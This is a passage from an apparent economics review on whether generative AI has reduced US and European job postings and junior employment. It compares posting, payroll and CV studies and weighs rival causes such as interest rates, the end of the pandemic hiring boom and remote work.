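| Translators, version B | 1,100 | 1,000 | 800 |

In both versions, translator postings fall by 22 log points after the reference quarter and roofer postings by about 10.5, so β for late 2024 is −12. In version A, β for early 2022 is zero because postings for the two occupations had been moving together. In version B, it is +10 because translator postings were already falling relative to roofer postings before ChatGPT existed, so the later relative fall of 12 log points could be a continuation of that decline.

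If AI caused the fall, β should be close to zero in every quarter before the release, then drop below zero and stay there. A flat line before the release suggests that the two groups would have kept moving together without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. No data can prove it, because two occupations can move together for years and then diverge for a different reason just as ChatGPT is released.

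### Three studies of the same postings

*Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper (Liu, Wang and Yu, 2025), gives the largest estimate of the fall in job postings. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) finds a somewhat smaller fall. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds a fall that started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

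| | Liu and colleagues | Cerina and colleagues | Audoly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| US postings | 285 million, 2018 to mid-2025 | 368 million, 2016–2025 | Lightcast data, 2018–2025 |
| Basis for ranking occupations | How easily AI could replace the worker | How much people use language models for the work | Whether AI can do the tasks, and whether people use it to automate them |
| Group expected to lose postings | Top half | Top quarter | Score of at least 0.2 out of 1 |
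| Comparison | Occupations with similar exposure to generative AI, adjusting for state and industry | Occupations in the same metropolitan area, industry and month | Occupations across the whole country |
| Relative change in postings | −12% on average, from −6% in the first year to −18% in the third | −8.6% | A decline that began before ChatGPT |
| Junior postings | Fell more than senior ones | Fell more than senior ones, but the gap opened in 2021–22 | Moved in parallel with senior ones |

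Liu and colleagues distinguish whether generative AI is useful for an occupation's tasks from whether an employer could realistically replace the worker. Exposure scores often combine the two. Replacement is harder if the job involves physical presence, responsibility for others or the risk of mistakes with serious consequences. University teachers and secretaries, for example, both have high exposure to generative AI, but secretaries are much easier to replace. The team sorted occupations into ten groups by exposure and, within each group, compared the more replaceable occupations with the less replaceable ones.

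The two kinds of occupation moved together before ChatGPT was released. A gap of about 5 percent appeared in the first quarter of 2023 and grew to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2025. The published percentages are approximations based on log points, so the 18 percent fall reported for the third year is actually just under 17 percent.

The evidence of a fall is weaker for the first year than for later years. To see what chance alone might produce, the team ran the analysis 400 times, each time labelling a random half of all occupations "replaceable". About 6.5 percent of these trials gave a first-year fall as large as the real one. Only 0.25 percent did so for the second year, and the real third-year result was outside the range of the trials.

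Cerina and colleagues also interpret their result as an effect of AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people actually use language models, rather than in those where the models merely could do the work. This supports their interpretation, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would most affect the occupations that use chatbots most. It is not decisive, though, because people use chatbots most in computer-based jobs, which have had other troubles since 2022.

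Audoly and colleagues measured exposure to AI with a score developed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. A task scores higher if AI could do most of it, if it appears in records of how people use AI, and if people use AI to automate it rather than to help with it. By this measure, 40 percent of workers are in occupations with no exposure, and less than 10 percent are in occupations that score 0.4 or more.

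In one event study, job postings for occupations highly exposed to AI began to fall behind those for less exposed occupations before 2022. The trend did not clearly change after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped growing after 2023, although AI kept improving. The researchers conclude that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but is not its main cause.

### Why the same data give different answers

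Much of the disagreement depends on what each team holds equal. Liu and colleagues show how their own estimate shrinks as they add adjustments.

| Adjustments | Average fall | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of postings for each job, and national changes each quarter | 23% | 16% | 31% |
| Also changes in each industry in each state | 18% | 12% | 25% |
| Also changes shared by occupations with similar exposure | 12% | 6% | 18% |

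The last adjustment affects the timing of the fall as well as its size. When Liu and colleagues leave it out, postings for replaceable occupations start falling before ChatGPT's release, much as in the New York Fed's results, and the parallel-trends test fails. The test also fails if they use a 2021 exposure index to form the ten groups. With a 2025 update of their preferred index, the fall is slightly smaller and becomes statistically significant only in the second year.

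The World Bank and New York Fed teams agree more than their headlines suggest. Both find an early decline when they compare broad groups of occupations. Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that the 2021 index performs badly because it does not measure generative AI specifically. Still, a result that passes the key test with only some indexes deserves less confidence than one that passes with all of them.

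Holding exposure equal could make the 12 percent figure too low. If AI reduced postings for secretaries and university teachers by the same 10 percent, this comparison would show no effect, because both occupations have high exposure.

The 12 percent estimate could also be too high, because the ten groups include occupations that generative AI barely affects. Among these, weaving-machine operators are classed as replaceable and police officers are not. If postings for weaving-machine operators fell relative to those for police officers, ChatGPT is very unlikely to be the reason, but the gap would still count towards the 12 percent. Separate estimates for each group would show whether postings fell most where AI is most useful.

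A relative fall can also come from growth in the comparison group. Liu and colleagues illustrate the divergence with secretaries, whose postings roughly halved after the release, and dentists, whose postings grew by almost 50 percent. In log points, the growth in postings for dentists accounts for more than a third of the gap. A training planner who read the whole gap as lost demand for secretaries would overestimate the loss.

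Differences in how the two studies handle industry may explain why Cerina and colleagues find an effect and the New York Fed team does not, even though both use scores based partly on how people use AI. In a national comparison, a slump at technology firms looks like a fall in exposed occupations, because many of those firms' staff are programmers and analysts. Cerina and colleagues instead compare occupations within the same industry, area and month, such as analysts and other staff at Chicago banks. If the early decline came mainly from a few industries, much of it would disappear in this comparison, leaving the later changes. Running both designs with the same exposure score would test this explanation.

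All three studies need several years of data from before 2022 to check for parallel trends. But in a note on AI adoption, the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that comparisons over long periods are difficult because the mix of jobs posted online probably differs from year to year. If more building firms began to advertise online, for example, demand for exposed occupations would appear to fall relative to demand for other occupations.

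None of these estimates gives the total number of postings that AI has removed. If exposed occupations made up 30 percent of all postings and AI left the rest unchanged, an 8.6 percent fall in their postings would reduce the total by 2.6 percent. But AI may well affect the other occupations too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that higher productivity can lower prices, and customers may then buy more of the same product or spend the savings elsewhere, which increases demand for workers. A comparison between occupations cannot detect an increase that they all share.

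### Junior and senior jobs

Many people fear that AI is removing entry-level jobs in particular, because junior staff often do the drafting, summarising and basic coding that AI does well. Liu and colleagues' results seem to support this. From late 2023 to mid-2025, postings for replaceable occupations fell by 19 percent if they asked for up to two years' experience, 14 percent for three to five years, and 10 percent for six or more.

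Postings that required a bachelor's degree fell by 18 percent, compared with 15 percent for those that required only high school and 7 percent for those that required an advanced degree. In the first year after the release, postings that required only high school had fallen most, and those that required an advanced degree had risen by about 5 percent.

Cerina and colleagues also find that junior postings in exposed occupations fell considerably more than senior ones. But the gap opened in 2021–22, during the recovery from the pandemic, and its trend did not change when ChatGPT appeared. Differences in how suitable jobs were for remote work explain the gap that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to AI.

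This finding raises a problem for the World Bank results. Liu and colleagues estimate the effects on junior and senior postings by comparing long periods after ChatGPT's release with the whole period before it, not quarter by quarter. If junior postings started to fall behind in 2021, they would still be below their 2018–2022 average in 2024, and the difference would appear as an effect of ChatGPT.

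The New York Fed team compared junior and senior postings within highly exposed occupations and found that the difference fluctuated without a clear trend. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) likewise found that both kinds of posting had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior postings stabilised sooner. Both economists work for Google, which has a commercial interest in AI, but the New York Fed has no such interest.

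The studies also define junior jobs differently. Liu and colleagues use the years of experience that employers ask for, but 55 percent of postings do not state this. The New York Fed and Google economists use Lightcast's labels, which depend on the wording of the posting. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), only 7 percent of sampled postings have the junior label, while 87 percent are labelled "intermediate" because they contain no clear language about seniority. An advertisement for an accounts assistant could therefore count as intermediate even if the employer expects to hire a school leaver. If many entry-level jobs are in the intermediate group, comparing junior and senior labels could miss a fall in entry-level hiring.

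On balance, the postings provide little support for the idea that ChatGPT reduced demand for junior staff more than for senior staff. Even so, young workers can suffer most when junior and senior postings fall equally. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody. By the end of it there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. Older age groups stay the same size because younger workers move into them. Payroll data can therefore show a sharp fall in the number of young workers even if employers have not cut junior hiring more than senior hiring.

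### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work

Interest rates are the main rival explanation for the fall in postings. In March 2022, the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of rate rises in four decades. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April of that year, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and fell sharply for the rest of 2022.

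Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this is no coincidence, because they regard information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services as especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty. These sectors employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations, but less than 2 percent of those in the least exposed.

They also doubt that companies could have replaced workers with AI so quickly. Businesses could not build ChatGPT's technology into their own software until March 2023, and the version with security guarantees for companies did not arrive until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

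This makes the 5 percent gap that Liu and colleagues find in early 2023 hard to attribute to AI. The objection is weaker for the larger gaps of 2024 and 2025. Employers can also postpone hiring because they expect AI to do some of the work soon, and employees can use a chatbot before their company has bought one.

The evidence for the interest-rate explanation is also incomplete. Exposed occupations lost more postings in early 2020 too, when the Federal Reserve was cutting rates. This suggests that they suffer more in downturns generally, not that higher rates caused the fall in 2022. *You're (not) Hired*, a study published by the US Census Bureau, tests the explanation more directly. It estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment up to mid-2025, and finds that highly exposed industries are not particularly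 sensitive to such changes. These results concern employment, so they do not settle what happened to postings, but they make it less likely that interest rates are the whole explanation.

The industry results from Liu and colleagues do not fit either explanation neatly. Postings for replaceable occupations in finance did not fall significantly, although Wang and colleagues find that finance and insurance postings have the highest average exposure of any sector. The largest fall, 40 percent, was in administrative and support services. That industry includes temporary staffing agencies, whose business tends to shrink quickly in any slowdown.

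Sweden helps separate the effects of interest rates and AI because its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. A fall in postings caused by higher rates should have started that spring, while one caused by AI should have started after November and been largest in the occupations most exposed to it. Researchers writing in ProMarket examined every advertisement on the Swedish public employment service's website and found little evidence that ChatGPT had affected postings.

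By contrast, a newer indicator links greater AI exposure to lower growth in vacancies. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) reports these results from the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, a French research group. The indicator compares occupations within the same sector up to the third quarter of 2026, whereas the US data described above end in 2025. For each additional 10 percentage points of AI exposure, growth in vacancies since the third quarter of 2022 was 12.4 percent lower in France, 10.8 percent lower in Germany and 10.2 percent lower in Sweden. Different end dates, exposure measures or comparison groups could explain why the two Swedish results disagree.

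The timing fits an effect of AI better in France than in the United States. The indicator shows no significant link between exposure to AI and vacancies before ChatGPT was released. A gap appeared in the third quarter of 2023, about when companies might plausibly have begun using AI, and has since widened. Vacancies fell at every level of experience, with no significant differences between levels. The researchers do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI, and the comparison within sectors cannot rule out other changes that affected office workers more than manual workers.

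The end of the pandemic hiring boom is one such change. Many employers recruited unusually large numbers of office and technology staff in 2021 and early 2022, so a return to normal may look like a new decline in a study that uses late 2022 as its baseline. For example, if employers posted 100 analyst jobs in 2019, 150 in mid-2022 and 100 in 2025, postings would have fallen by a third since mid-2022 but would be no lower than before the pandemic.

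Job advertisements in Europe shifted in a similar way. According to Cedefop, vocational occupations accounted for more than 36 percent of online advertisements in 2019. Their share then fell, but it rose by a similar amount after 2022 and was roughly back to its 2019 level by early 2025. Software developers, database specialists and marketing professionals were among the occupations whose shares fell most after 2022, while the shares for mechanics, construction workers and transport workers rose. Cedefop notes that the reversal coincided with the spread of generative AI, but that a recovery in construction and manufacturing may have contributed.

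Remote work is even harder to separate from AI exposure, because most jobs that people can do from home involve producing text, code or analysis on a computer. In the United Kingdom, *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.82 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work, so the two measures share about two-thirds of their variation. It also finds that official counts of online advertisements fell in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but the relationship between exposure and hiring was changing before then.

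Employers greatly expanded remote hiring during the pandemic and later withdrew some of it. If that withdrawal reduced postings for analysts and translators but not for roofers, an event study could wrongly attribute the fall to AI. Researchers can adjust for remote work, as Cerina and colleagues do, but suitability for AI and suitability for remote work are so highly correlated that few occupations have one without the other. The adjustment may therefore be imprecise, or remove some of AI's effect along with that of remote work.

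### Fewer exposed jobs, or different tasks?

Most of these studies give each occupation a fixed exposure score, so they cannot detect a change in what the job involves. For example, a count of translator postings would stay the same if a translation agency advertised as many jobs as before but asked applicants to check machine translations and advise clients instead of drafting translations.

To capture such changes, Wang and colleagues measured the exposure of individual postings. They sampled 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and used a language model to extract three to ten tasks from each. A second model scored each task 1, 0.5 or 0 by the time-halving rule that Mouchel and colleagues also use. Tasks that involved specialised skills counted double. A posting for a technical consultant who develops web applications scored 0.87, while one for a retail sales associate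 scored 0.07.

Average exposure can then fall in two ways. Employers can advertise fewer of the more exposed jobs, which is reallocation, or they can remove exposed tasks from the jobs they continue to advertise, which is redesign. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues grouped postings by occupation, industry and seniority and compared each later quarter with 2021:

change in average exposure = Σ(*w*₁ − *w*₀)*E*₀ + Σ*w*₀(*E*₁ − *E*₀) + Σ(*w*₁ − *w*₀)(*E*₁ − *E*₀)

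Here *w* is a job type's share of postings and *E* is its exposure. The 0 marks the starting period and the 1 marks the later one. The first sum measures reallocation, the second measures redesign and the third measures their interaction. An invented case with two job types shows how the formula works.

| | Share before | Share after | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
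| Drivers | 50% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Average exposure starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.32, a fall of 0.08.

- **Reallocation:** if only the shares had changed, the average would have fallen by 0.04, because a tenth of postings moved from a job type that scored 0.6 to one that scored 0.2.
- **Redesign:** if only the tasks had changed, the average would have fallen by 0.05, because half of the postings would have become 0.1 less exposed.
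- **Interaction:** these two effects add up to 0.09, which is 0.01 too much. The redesign figure assumes that half of all postings are still for analysts, when only 40 percent are.

In the US data from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, reallocation accounted for 52 percent of the movement in exposure, redesign for 39.5 percent and the interaction for 8.5 percent. Wang and colleagues calculated these shares from the size of each component, ignoring whether it raised or lowered exposure. The same method would give 40, 50 and 10 percent in the invented case, even though the interaction reduced the fall. The shares therefore don't show that reallocation caused exactly 52 percent of the fall in exposure.

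The total fall in average exposure was also small, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards, or less than 4 percent. Employers still advertise a lot of work that AI could speed up.

The evidence of redesign is interesting mainly because the rival causes explain it less easily. Higher interest rates could lead a bank to advertise fewer analyst jobs, but they give it little reason to change which tasks an analyst does. Redesign had almost no effect on exposure until the third quarter of 2023, then reduced it by increasing amounts. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis within each sector, the redesign effect stayed about the same, and the reallocation effect shrank but did not disappear.

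However, changes in postings do not necessarily mean that jobs have been redesigned. As employers let AI draft more of their advertisements, the listed tasks may change even if the work does not. The occupational groups are also broad enough to hide shifts between kinds of work. If banks hired fewer web developers and more security specialists within the same official occupation, the change would count as redesign.

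Reallocation can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI, as the results by seniority show. It accounted for 71 percent of the movement after mid-2023 among senior jobs, 60 percent among junior jobs and 48 percent among intermediate ones. But employers began to shift away from the more exposed senior jobs in the second quarter of 2022, two quarters before ChatGPT was released and just after interest rates began to rise.

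## Do payrolls and CVs confirm what the postings suggest?

Payroll records and CVs confirm part of what the postings suggest. In US data, employment of young people in AI-exposed occupations has fallen behind since 2022, mainly because firms hire fewer of them. In most of the posting studies, by contrast, advertisements for junior and senior staff fell roughly together. Danish records and US national surveys show much smaller effects or none, so it is unclear how far the US result holds beyond the firms in the data.

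### What payrolls and CVs record

A payroll lists everyone a firm pays each month, usually with their age, job title and salary. Over a year, payrolls can show whether a firm that advertises fewer jobs is employing fewer people or has fewer leavers to replace. If the workforce is shrinking, they can also show whether fewer people are joining or more are leaving. They don't record which skills an employer asked for or which vacancies stayed empty.

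CVs on sites such as LinkedIn let researchers follow workers from one firm to the next. However, people write their own CVs, often update them late and rarely state their pay. Managers and professionals are also more likely than other workers to have one online.

Neither source is inflated by advertisements for jobs that employers never fill.

### Young workers on US payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Their August 2026 edition covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, mainly using the scores from the 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues. They report six facts:

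1. There is no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
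3. The gap is growing. By the same measure, it was 15 percent in July 2025.
4. It comes from reduced hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.
5. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising.
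6. Base pay has changed little. This excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

The 19 percent figure combines a fall with a rise. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a relative decline of 19 percent.

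Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in the others. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen by about 2 percent, not 19 percent. The 19 percent measure counts some choices twice, because a young person who becomes an electrician instead of a bookkeeper lowers the number in the exposed groups and raises the number in the others.

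The gap has also grown less than the study's headlines might suggest, by 4 percentage points on a like-for-like basis. The first edition led with a 13 percent decline, 6 points below today's 19 percent, but the 13 percent figure came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Payrolls and postings may be more consistent than they look. As Iscenko and Curto Millet's example showed, an equal cut in hiring at every level shrinks the youngest age group most. This effect may be larger in exposed occupations because their workers tend to start later, often after a degree. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree, where this explanation is weaker.

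### How much of the gap could AI explain?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect. To test other explanations, they compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations and adjust for one difference at a time. The table gives the gap between the two groups in employment growth for 22–25-year-olds, in percentage points.

| Adjustment | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
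|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference, but adjusting for education halves the gap in the first sample and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the second. With all three adjustments, neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero.

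It is hard to know which figure is closer to the truth, and the economists treat the two as a range. If AI is best at reproducing what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is better. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment still grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. Exposure made much less difference in occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees.

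Some of the divergence also came before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, which came by November 2022, only reversed the earlier gain. The remaining 17 came afterwards, which counts against the idea that employers were merely correcting for pandemic hiring.

The best evidence that AI plays a role is the difference between automating and complementary use, which interest rates and remote work do not obviously explain. In a regression that includes both kinds of use, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation is associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, 4 percent for those aged 26 to 30, and 1 percent or less for those over 40. However, the usage records come only from Anthropic's Claude.

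Missing job titles add some uncertainty. About 30 percent of the records lack one, and the economists fill many of these gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent with gaps filled this way, and by 8 percent with none filled.

National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. The survey estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed occupations did much better in the survey than at ADP's clients.

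Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this discrepancy. Without weights, the survey gap is 4.7 points. The ADP sample also contains few very small firms and, by design, no firms founded since 2021. If young people who would once have joined large companies now join start-ups, the ADP data would show a loss that did not occur in the whole economy.

In a summary of the new edition, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists write that no single study, including their own, is definitive, and that the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. The payrolls give training planners good evidence that beginners in exposed office jobs are having a harder time at many established US firms, but the 19 percent figure should not be applied to a whole state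 or country.

### Firms that recruit people to integrate AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms, because comparing occupations cannot show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that hire fewer beginners. The May 2026 version combines Revelio Labs' data on the careers of about 65 million US workers with nearly 199 million postings from 281,111 firms.

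They use the postings to find out which firms have adopted generative AI. A search for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" finds 603,152 postings. A language model then reads these and keeps the 131,845 in which the employer wants someone to build generative AI into its work. A bank that advertises for an engineer to connect a language model to its loan system would count as an adopter, but one that only wants applicants familiar with ChatGPT should not. By this test, 10,433 firms had adopted generative AI by March 2025. These firms make up 3.7 percent of the firms and 16 percent of the employment in the data.

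From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. In early 2023 it began to fall at adopters relative to the others, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

The fall in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave than those elsewhere, which made the fall smaller, and slightly more of them were promoted. Adopting firms also posted fewer junior jobs over the same period, which matches the slower hiring seen in the CVs.

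Even if AI caused the whole fall in junior jobs at adopting firms, the effect on total junior employment would be small. Adopters account for 16 percent of all jobs and a smaller share of junior ones, so a 9 percent fall at these firms amounts to less than 1.5 percent of junior jobs in the data. Some of the people these firms did not hire will have found work elsewhere.

An obvious objection is that adopters were never much like other firms.

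| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors as a share of employees | 41% | 55% |
| Juniors who work in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |
| Firms in professional services | 28% | 15% |

A slump in technology could therefore reduce junior employment at adopters even if AI had no effect. To account for this, Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, and adjust for anything that affects juniors across a whole industry. They still find a fall of roughly 9 percent. They also find no evidence that junior employment at these firms responds differently to unexpected changes in interest rates.

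These checks rule out many alternative explanations, but not a cause that affects only juniors at firms like these. For example, a company moving its junior work abroad might invest in AI as part of the same reorganisation. An equal cut in hiring at all levels could also explain part of the gap between juniors and seniors, because promotions continually move people from junior grades into senior ones.

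Another difficulty is that junior employment at adopters began to fall before most of them had advertised for an AI integrator. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first such advertisement before 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms reduced hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. But when they align adopters by the date of their first advertisement, junior employment does not differ significantly from that at other firms in the two years before it, and starts to fall about two quarters after. If firms had cut hiring in anticipation, the gap should have appeared earlier, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

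The definition also misses firms whose employees use chatbots without any formal project. If such firms also hire fewer juniors, the comparison understates the effect.

### Studies that find little effect

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links Denmark's official records to surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Because the surveys identify who used AI chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard don't have to infer it from an occupation or a job posting.

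In the revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on earnings or recorded hours for individual workers or whole workplaces, and can rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. According to a summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the same is true of early-career jobs.

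The work itself did change. Employers added tasks such as overseeing AI, and some workers who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings. Humlum warns that people who look only at employment and wage totals will miss these changes.

The Danish data end much earlier than the ADP data, but timing alone can't explain the different results, because the ADP gap was already large by 2024. The choice of comparison may matter more. All 11 Danish occupations are exposed to AI, so if employers had cut back on beginners whether or not they had adopted chatbots, comparing adopters with others would not detect it. The Danish results are strong evidence that using chatbots had not reduced the pay or hours of people in work, but weaker evidence about people still looking for a first job.

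US unemployment figures also show little difference by exposure to AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), updates an analysis of the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. Because the increases are so similar, they look like the result of a general slowdown rather than of AI.

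This comparison is especially likely to miss problems among beginners. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never worked belong to neither group. Young workers are also a small part of the total, and the monthly survey interviews too few of them for precise results by age and occupation. SIEPR reports separately that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, but we can't tell the cause from that figure.

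Evidence from firms is similarly reassuring about total employment. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 5 percent of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. It also cites a study of firms that adopted AI, in which employment grew by 10 percent over the next two years, although growing firms may have more money to spend on AI. A firm can employ more people overall while hiring fewer beginners, so this result does not contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger's. A Federal Reserve note in the same review is harder to reconcile with their result, because it found no negative effect of AI adoption on firms' job postings.

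### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* gave a much larger estimate, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a non-profit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded to help workers adapt to AI.

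The 1.5 million figure is an estimate based on a trend line, not a count of people who lost or failed to get a job. The researchers extend the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present, where it reaches about 33.4 million. Actual employment is about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million lower.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when it was about 32.6 million. If it had stayed at that level, it would still be about 800,000 below the trend line. More than half of the current shortfall against the trend therefore consists of jobs that employers would have had to add after April 2023 to keep up with it.

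A small change in the trend line's growth rate makes a large difference to the shortfall. If white-collar employment was 31.2 million in 2019, growth of 1 percent a year would bring it to about 33.4 million after seven years, as in the report. Growth of 0.75 percent a year would bring it to only 32.9 million, and the shortfall would be 1.0 million instead of 1.5 million.

The fall of 700,000 is firmer evidence, since it doesn't depend on a trend, and the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. But it doesn't show what caused the fall, and according to Irwin and Brown, the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The report's subtitle, as the Burning Glass Institute lists it, omits this caveat and presents AI as the reason the first rung of office careers is narrowing.

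RAISE US funded the research on the career ladder. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has more than $500 million to spend on new forms of education and training, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its work depends on the view that AI will force many people to change careers.

The report also finds that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. For an industry where entry-level jobs average 20 percent of postings, a share 8 percent below average would be 18.4 percent. The shift is modest, and the average includes the unusual hiring of 2021 and 2022. But the shift is in the same direction as the payroll and CV results, and the data cover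 more recent months than the earlier posting studies.

### Fewer first jobs, less experience

Missing out on a first job can cost a worker more than a year's pay, because people learn much of what makes them valuable by doing simple work under supervision. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite research showing that early earnings strongly influence lifetime income. NPower (2026), working with the Burning Glass Institute, reports that beginners in technology used to build skills and prove their reliability by answering helpdesk requests, testing software and writing basic code. Employers now want early-career staff with two or three years' experience, which is hard to get if nobody hires beginners.

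The problem extends to jobs that people without degrees have used to move up. In testimony to the US Senate, Heck calls these "Gateway" jobs and gives secretaries, bookkeepers and customer service staff as examples. Gateway jobs make up half of the ten largest occupations with high AI exposure. Heck argues that AI can do harm by reducing the number of these jobs and by reducing what people learn in them. Payrolls can reveal only the loss of jobs. A junior bookkeeper who only approves entries made by software may never learn to spot a mistake, but still counts as employed.

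Employers have a reason to hire beginners only if the beginners' work covers most of the cost of training them. Suppose a graduate analyst at Tarn Valley Foods costs $65,000 in the first year, including training, and produces routine reports worth $45,000 and other work worth $20,000, so the firm breaks even. If software can produce the reports for almost nothing, the same graduate costs $45,000 more than the remaining work is worth. The firm could recover that once the analyst is experienced, but only if the analyst stays. It may prefer to recruit someone another company has trained, and if every firm does the same, the supply of experienced analysts eventually shrinks.

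Such a shortage would be harmful because employers seem to want more of what beginners learn on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring, than in other occupations.

AI might also help beginners gain experience faster. SIEPR describes a call-centre study in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by about 30 percent among novices and less-skilled staff. If a new recruit becomes useful in two months instead of six, hiring beginners becomes cheaper. But better performance with an assistant does not prove that people have learned to do the work without it. So far, payroll data also do not show employers in exposed occupations hiring more beginners as a result.

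Employment among workers in their late twenties will help show how long the damage lasts. If young people are only starting their careers later, those who were not hired at 22 should catch up within a few years. Among 26–30-year-olds in the ADP data, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is about 5 to 7 points, much smaller than for the youngest group. If the gap widens as today's 22–25-year-olds reach that age, that will suggest many of them never entered the exposed occupations.

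## Can postings forecast which skills will be needed?

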